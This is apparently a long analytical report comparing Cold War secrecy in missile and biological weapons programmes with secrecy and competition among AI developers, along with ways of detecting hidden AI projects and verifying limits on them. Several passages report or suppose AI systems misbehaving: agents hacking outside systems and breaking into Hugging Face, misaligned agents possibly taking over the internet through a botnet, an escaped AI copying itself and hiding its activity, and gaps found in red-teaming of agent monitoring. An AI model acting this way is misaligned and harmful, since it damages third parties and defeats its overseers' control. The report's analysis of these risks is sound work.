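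CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 Soviet missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, but they found no trace of work on that scale. They still could not rule out the missiles, because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was looking for launch sites, which ended the flights over its territory.

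Khrushchev was bluffing about the size of the Soviet missile force. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, reported in 1961 that the force hardly existed and that Khrushchev wanted to make it look enormous. Secrecy made the bluff possible because outsiders could not count the missiles. A bluff costs less than a crash programme and carries no risk of an accident, but it can make a rival start a crash programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that progress in AI is also fairly easy to fake.

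### What the satellites found

The first usable American satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960. By the following summer, better pictures showed what launch sites looked like and where some of them were. In June 1961, most American agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate prepared for the government, reduced the figure to between 10 and 25.

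That estimate was still too high, partly because the agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas and allowed for sites they had missed. Their new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 was much better, as there turned out to be 91. The Air Force disagreed with the new estimate and predicted about 250.

The photographs did support the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many intercontinental missiles. The Americans had been wrong mainly about how soon the threat would arrive.

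By September 1961, the United States had about forty intercontinental missiles, roughly ten times the Soviet number. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American effort hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Soviet Union was already developing such missiles, so better intelligence might have delayed this danger but probably would not have prevented it.

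Soviet secrecy also hid a disaster in October 1960, when a new missile exploded at the Tyuratam test site. Later Soviet and Russian accounts describe crews repairing the fully fuelled rocket under pressure to launch it before the anniversary of the revolution. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, had died in an air crash. Parkinson and Potter report that secret sources later told the CIA that hundreds of people had been killed or injured.

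Of the accidents described here, this one is the best example of trading safety for speed, because people skipped a basic precaution to save time. Testing then stopped for about three months, perhaps out of caution, or perhaps because the site needed that long to replace the people and equipment it had lost.

### A secret programme behind a treaty

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons.

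The Soviet Union kept expanding its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a much larger programme, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of which appeared to be civilian. Other countries did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

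Many of the people involved believed they were in a race. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that they had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. Some of the scientists were not convinced. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the claim was false but did not necessarily tell the people making decisions.

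The United States let foreign journalists watch it destroy its weapons, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet Union had already decided to expand its own programme, so a better tour could not have prevented that. Still, the episode shows how hard it can be to convince a rival that a programme has stopped, because the work could have moved elsewhere. Soviet officials apparently claimed that it had gone to universities and private companies.

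*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history concludes that American intelligence officers spread false stories that the United States still had a secret germ weapons programme. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was doing the same. How much the stories contributed is uncertain because the Soviet documents remain secret. Similarly, a company or state that exaggerates its AI progress to discourage a rival might make the rival speed up instead.

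### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) disproved this by mapping where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres south from the laboratory. Animals died in villages up to 50 kilometres away along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind on 2 April.

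Sources give different death tolls. Soviet doctors reported 64 deaths in 1988. A later government list, used to compensate families, has 68 names. Meselson and colleagues removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which gave 66. They estimated that the spores released into the air weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

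The military laboratory did not warn the city. Local doctors had to work out the cause from their patients, and laboratory tests did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. Of the 62 victims whose date of death is known, 41 died after that day. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known what they were facing. The delay mattered because symptoms can take weeks to appear after a person inhales the spores, which leaves time to give antibiotics first.

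Once they had a diagnosis, civilian health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But because of the false explanation, officials also wasted effort stopping vehicles to confiscate and burn uninspected meat.

The KGB seized hospital and public health records. American intelligence had satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, analysts looked at them more carefully only after newspapers reported the outbreak, and then found signs such as roadblocks and decontamination trucks. Even so, when Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, several of the scientists who later disproved it thought it was plausible. Investigators could not work in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. That year, President Boris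 Yeltsin admitted the weapons programme had existed, but under Vladimir Putin the Russian government went back to denying it.

The case is strong evidence that secrecy can hide an accident and make it deadlier. It does not show that hurry caused the accident, because Meselson and colleagues could not establish what caused the release. The programme continued for more than a decade afterwards.

The Soviet programme had once been more careful. In 1937, a researcher at a secret institute near Moscow unknowingly caught plague during an experiment, travelled to the capital and infected two other people. All three died. Soviet leaders then moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres away, according to Zilinskas. Despite the secrecy, they acted on a danger that had reached their own city, yet Compound 19 later operated in a city of 1.2 million people.

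### Whose estimates to trust

Secrecy has made it easier both to overestimate and to underestimate rival weapons programmes. The United States overestimated the German bomb programme and the Soviet missile force, and Soviet officials believed the American biological weapons programme was continuing after it had ended. But Germany underestimated the American bomb project, the United States expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came, and outsiders did not grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

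Some of the errors benefited the people who made them. Compton's fear seems to have been sincere, but his warning was also an argument for speeding up his own project. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted his country to catch up in genetic engineering and won support by stressing its military uses. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, though former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was the programme's most influential advocate.

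People who gain nothing from a threat being real are not necessarily more accurate, and people with an opposing interest may be useful. In June 1961, the American Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, correctly estimated that the Soviet Union had only "a few" intercontinental missiles. A government that hears about a rival's secret AI project from a company seeking funds or lighter regulation should look for a second estimate from someone who would gain nothing if the threat were real.

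### Differences between weapons and AI

These cases cannot show how often secrecy leads to a mistaken race or a hidden accident. Historians know about them because Germany lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists defected and the United States released old files. The record leaves out programmes that stayed secret and most occasions when a government suspected a rival, checked and did nothing. Even the Soviet biological programme is only partly known. According to Zilinskas, the officers who ran it have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack.

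The weapons also differ from near-human AI in ways that affect the risk of losing control. A plutonium core can kill a careless scientist, but it cannot deceive people or resist being locked away. The Sverdlovsk outbreak ended partly because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. An AI system that escaped control might copy itself to other computers and hide what it was doing, so a concealed accident could keep getting worse.

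A bomb or missile doesn't help its makers design the next one. American agencies took about four years to correct their view of the Soviet missile force, and the Soviet Union still had few missiles when they did. If a secret AI project could automate its own research, correcting such a mistake even a few months later might be too late.

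## What today's AI developers hide, how close they are, and what competition does to safety

By November 2026, there was evidence that AI had begun to speed up research at one leading company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR combined the results of many tests into one score and compared how quickly Anthropic's internal models improved before and after October 2025. The yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, or 1.9 times the old pace.

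METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. The result also depends on how difficult METR assumes the test questions are, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under its other assumptions. METR concluded that changes in the growth of computing power could not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. METR also guesses that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

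### How soon AI could take over AI research

At the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's report that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and METR attributes about 80% of it to AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

If the pace had risen to only 1.1 times its old level, the same calculation would give 1.08, which is hardly any boost.

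The group's main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is somewhat beyond near-human AI, which only has to come close to skilled people. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

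They compared several methods:

| Method | Expected date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
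| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from the same company. In August, even the group's most aggressive model put the probability that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the forecasters mostly look for faults in the model.

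The AI Futures Project's views have changed a great deal within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to 75%. In April, the group reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates. Three months later, the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

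Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan were more sceptical the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

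That gap matters for METR's estimate because most of the tests in its score have clear goals and checkable results. A model could improve quickly on them and still choose poor research projects. Their argument about slow organisations is less reassuring for a race between developers. A hospital or a court may take years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can give one to its own researchers as soon as it works.

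### Strong models that stay inside

The leading companies do not hide that their best models are internal, as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its best product, and within days revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

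Rivals learn from an announcement like this that a stronger model exists, but the company chooses which achievement to show. They still don't know how reliable the model is, what it costs to run or how much it helps with research. A project's rate of progress can therefore stay secret even if everyone knows about its models. The public didn't see METR's estimate of a speed-up until November 2026, about a year after the speed-up began, and some of the evidence stayed confidential even then.

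An earlier sign came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This helped rivals less than a measurement would have, because they could tell that Anthropic was speeding up but not whether it was moving 10% faster or twice as fast.

Some models may never reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful internal models. The sources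 are anonymous, and what employees believe does not establish how dangerous the models are.

If these employees are right, withholding the models protects the public from misuse, but it also lengthens the deployment lag. A company can keep using a withheld model for research, while its rivals have fewer chances to see what the model can do. Caution about release can therefore make a race more secret unless the company also limits how it uses the model internally or tells outsiders about it.

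### How far apart the rivals are

In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei estimated how close rivals are to each other. He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These are one chief executive's estimates, and his company competes with the others, but he has better information than most outsiders.

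Leads this small are close to the dangerous case in the basic race, where rivals are tempted to drop their precautions. The race among American companies is more precarious than the race with China, because a company a few months ahead could lose its lead if one model is delayed. A lead of 6 to 12 months over China leaves more room for delay, as long as it lasts.

A lead measured in months can also come to represent more progress. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of a Chinese one, and that both have been moving at the old pace. If the American company then speeds up to 1.9 times that pace and its rival does not, a year later it will be ahead by:

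9 + 12 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 20 months of progress at the old pace

The gap would grow more slowly if the Chinese company also used AI to speed up its research or copied what the leader had learned. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, is a cheaper way to catch up. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

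How much Chinese developers depend on distillation affects how much time a careful American developer in the lead would have. If they depend on it heavily, they will fall behind when American companies keep their best models internal, because they can't easily train on those models' outputs. If they rely mostly on their own research, withholding models will slow them much less. In either case, comparing Chinese models with released American ones understates the American lead, because it leaves out the internal models.

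Other projects could join the race if methods spread. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Few of these programmes could afford to train a leading model today. The rest would matter more if someone published a leading model's weights or if better methods made training much cheaper.

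### Whether China and the United States are racing

American officials often speak as if China were certain to race. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence, in what China says or does, that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some people telling the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. The US Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates of Soviet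 missile numbers.

Rendall and colleagues also cite evidence for the other side, an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements are also weak evidence about secret work. An outsider who relied on the Soviet Union's official position on biological weapons would have been badly wrong. Rendall and colleagues show that the claim of a Chinese race needs better support than it has received, but they do not rule out a hidden Chinese project.

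American policy has been inconsistent too. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, and President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet in early 2025, his administration targeted recently hired government staff for dismissal, including many who worked on AI and its safety. It has also loosened export controls several times, letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win whatever the consequences would be unlikely to allow.

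On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to possible future laws. Basu summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The administration has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

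So neither government fits the description of a state racing secretly towards superintelligence, although Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. Competition between American companies is much easier to document. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described how the company could reach a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

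### What competition has done to safety work

Companies have reduced some precautions. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days, down from months, to check new models for dangerous abilities. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true. The shorter testing times are documented, but they don't show how many problems the testers missed as a result.

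Changes to written policies are better evidence of motive, because companies have given competition as a reason for them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. The company said it might adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors pressed ahead.

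These policies resemble the example of two projects and a month of testing, in which each project's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A company that would relax its standards if its rival did may be acting reasonably from its own point of view. But a false report that a rival has cut corners could lower standards at both companies, and secrecy makes such a report hard to disprove.

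In other cases, there is evidence of a safety failure but not of its cause. Basu reports a *New York Times* finding that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes gaps in the system OpenAI used that summer to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Competition might explain either failure, but executives might also have thought the warnings were mistaken or found the monitoring harder to build than they expected, which could happen at a company with no rivals.

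Some people inside the companies blame the race. According to Axios, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he believed it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he also thought Anthropic was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

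These people know far more than outsiders about how their companies work, and some were criticising their own employers. Their statements are good evidence that informed staff think the pace is unsafe, but weaker evidence about what the companies would have done without competition, which nobody has been able to observe.

Faster progress can also make existing precautions inadequate, even if no one cuts them. Suppose a company needs a month of testing for every six months of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, it makes the same progress in a little over three months, so it needs that month of testing about twice as often. AI can help with the tests, but if it speeds up testing less than development, safety work will fall behind even as the company spends more on it.

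Competition can improve safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He admits that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

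His evidence comes from his own experience of recruitment, and a company has an interest in believing that its success makes its rivals safer. The mechanism also works only if people can see what a company does. An engineer choosing between two jobs can compare published safety policies, but not how carefully each company watches its unannounced internal models. The race to the top therefore probably has the least effect on those models, where a secret race would be most dangerous.

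Companies have also slowed down somewhat after something went wrong. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". These actions show that commercial pressure does not always determine what companies do. But the pause came after an accident, whereas the formal models mostly deal with how much care a project takes beforehand.

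### The first attempts to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing AI progress because AI was playing a growing role in its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in caused little economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could do catastrophic harm. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

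He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access to its work much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

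Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon said they supported the idea of pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The heads of AI companies have supported pacing much more broadly than earlier calls for restraint, but a company gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's models show why a company might sincerely want a joint slowdown and still race if it doubts that the others will keep to it.

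Amodei wrote in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are often only a few months apart.

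The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect on the danger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run but not other research, so researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when training begins.

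The six-week and three-day figures could both be right because they measure different things. Anthropic may lose customers if its model comes later, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also achieve its stated purpose, since better security makes the next model harder to steal whenever training starts. But it gives society almost no extra time to prepare, and it doesn't show that a company would accept a delay long enough to provide that time.

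A different measure in the same essay could have a larger effect. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait applies each time a new model is ready to help build the next, so the delays add up. Lifland gives these median estimates, which assume that a waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

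| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period are very uncertain, and they generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. If only American companies waited, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up about a third to four-fifths of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. An American company that adopted the longer period alone might lose its whole lead over its domestic rivals. A company could also easily break the rule in secret, because the banned activity takes place entirely inside the company.

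Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

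Amodei's own figures suggest that a slowdown would need international agreement. He thinks American companies lead by 6 to 12 months, so a slowdown limited to the United States could not provide an extra year or two without giving up that lead, unless export controls or better security also slowed China. He does call for coordination with China, but Lifland objects that the second essay mentions it only sparingly and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei asserts, but does not really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

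Other critics distrust calls for a slowdown because of who is making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to sell shares and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A limit on the pace of progress might preserve the current ranking of companies, and a large company can afford audits whose cost would ruin a small one.

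This is a good reason to look closely at who writes the rules and whom they burden, but it does not settle whether slowing down would make AI safer. A leader may propose a slowdown because it profits from staying ahead, because it fears losing control, or both. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a clear lead can gain by pausing even if its rival keeps racing, so the leader would probably be the first to offer restraint even if its concern were sincere.

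A company's lobbying sometimes shows what it wants better than its essays do. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI may have objected to the details of those proposals. But a company that wants its rivals to slow down needs some way for outsiders to check them, and it would have to accept the same checks.

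## Whether hidden projects can be detected and limits checked

Anyone checking on a rival's AI project needs to know whether it exists, how large it is and what its systems can do. Most evidence from outside concerns the project's existence and size. Capability matters more when systems are near human level, and it is much harder to observe.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
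| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how large it is | Small or hidden sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity use | Size | Other industries use as much power, and a state can generate its own |
| Chip sales and factory records | How much computing power a buyer has | Smugglers and resellers break the trail |
| Researchers' jobs and publications | That a project may have begun | AI can replace the staff whose movements would give it away |
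| Spies and intercepted messages | Existence and purpose, sometimes capability | Rivals can plant false information |
| Whistleblowers | Capability and safety problems | Few people may know, and they may be afraid to speak |

### What satellites and power meters can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers, though the building covers only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

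A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

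Electricity records can narrow a search for a hidden AI project but can't identify one, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, constant power. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A state could therefore power a large site without using the grid. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, computing that needs 130 MW now would need 10 MW in about five and a half years.

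A state could also put its computers underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train leading models. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. If someone is hiding them, they can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

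But a secret project may not need a hidden building, because a company can run its strongest internal models in a well-known data centre.

### Chips and the people who use them

Investigators can use sales records to find computing power that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house them for only 15% of the total. Investigators could probably trace most of the other 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden project today.

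Researchers can reveal a secret project's purpose when they stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were working on a bomb. A similar halt in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research private.

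Insiders are the best source on a hidden project's capabilities. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses the objection that a large secret project would leak, since the risk rises with the number of people who know about it. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 95% with 300 people and 26% with 30. A project that uses AI to replace most of its researchers would therefore become harder to detect just as it was becoming more dangerous.

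### Progress that needs no new computers

As AI methods improve, projects need less hardware, which weakens every form of detection that depends on size. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to build, and better methods cut this by two-thirds each year. After just over two years, 10,000 would be enough, and a site that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Two years later, the project would fit in a site that looks like an ordinary office.

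A sudden discovery would be harder to detect, because it could make a project much more capable without more chips or electricity. Only someone who knew about the research or could test the resulting system would be able to tell.

### Tracking chips and checking what they do

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI. Any such scheme has to track new chips, find existing ones and make sure known chips follow the rules.

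New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre, where inspectors could check that it was still there.

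Existing chips are harder to track. Four of the proposals cap the computation used to train a model, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. The strictest would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Satellites can reliably spot only groups at least about 600 times that size, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on sales records and informants.

Inspectors must then check what the known chips are doing without learning all their owner's secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices that record the data passing through a data centre's network. The owner commits to the records so it can't alter them later. Inspectors pick some at random and check them on computers with no outside connection.

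Inspectors would not need to check many records. If they test one in every thousand, a developer that falsifies 1,000 records has a 63% chance of being caught. With 5,000 false records, the chance is over 99%. Hiding a large training run would involve falsifying far more records than that.

Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training one model across many groups usually involves exchanging very large updates, while serving customers mostly involves sending text. At 10 megabytes per second, sending a full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours at one byte per parameter. But developers are getting better at training with less communication, so this limit may become less effective.

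Near human level, inspectors would need to know what a finished model is being used for, as well as whether a new one is being trained. Thousands of copies of a finished model might be doing AI research, and their network traffic could look much like that of copies answering customers' questions. To enforce a limit on internal use, inspectors would have to see enough of the work to recognise a violation.

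No single check is likely to be reliable, so most proposals combine several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, all six together would miss only 1.6%. But the first three work only on chips that inspectors know about, so at a hidden site only the other three could help, and 12.5% of violations would go undetected.

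Much of this equipment is still at an early stage. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, concluded that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor a rival's computing power without its cooperation.

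### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspectors can often settle a dispute with a physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No measurement can yet show whether an AI system will cause harm.

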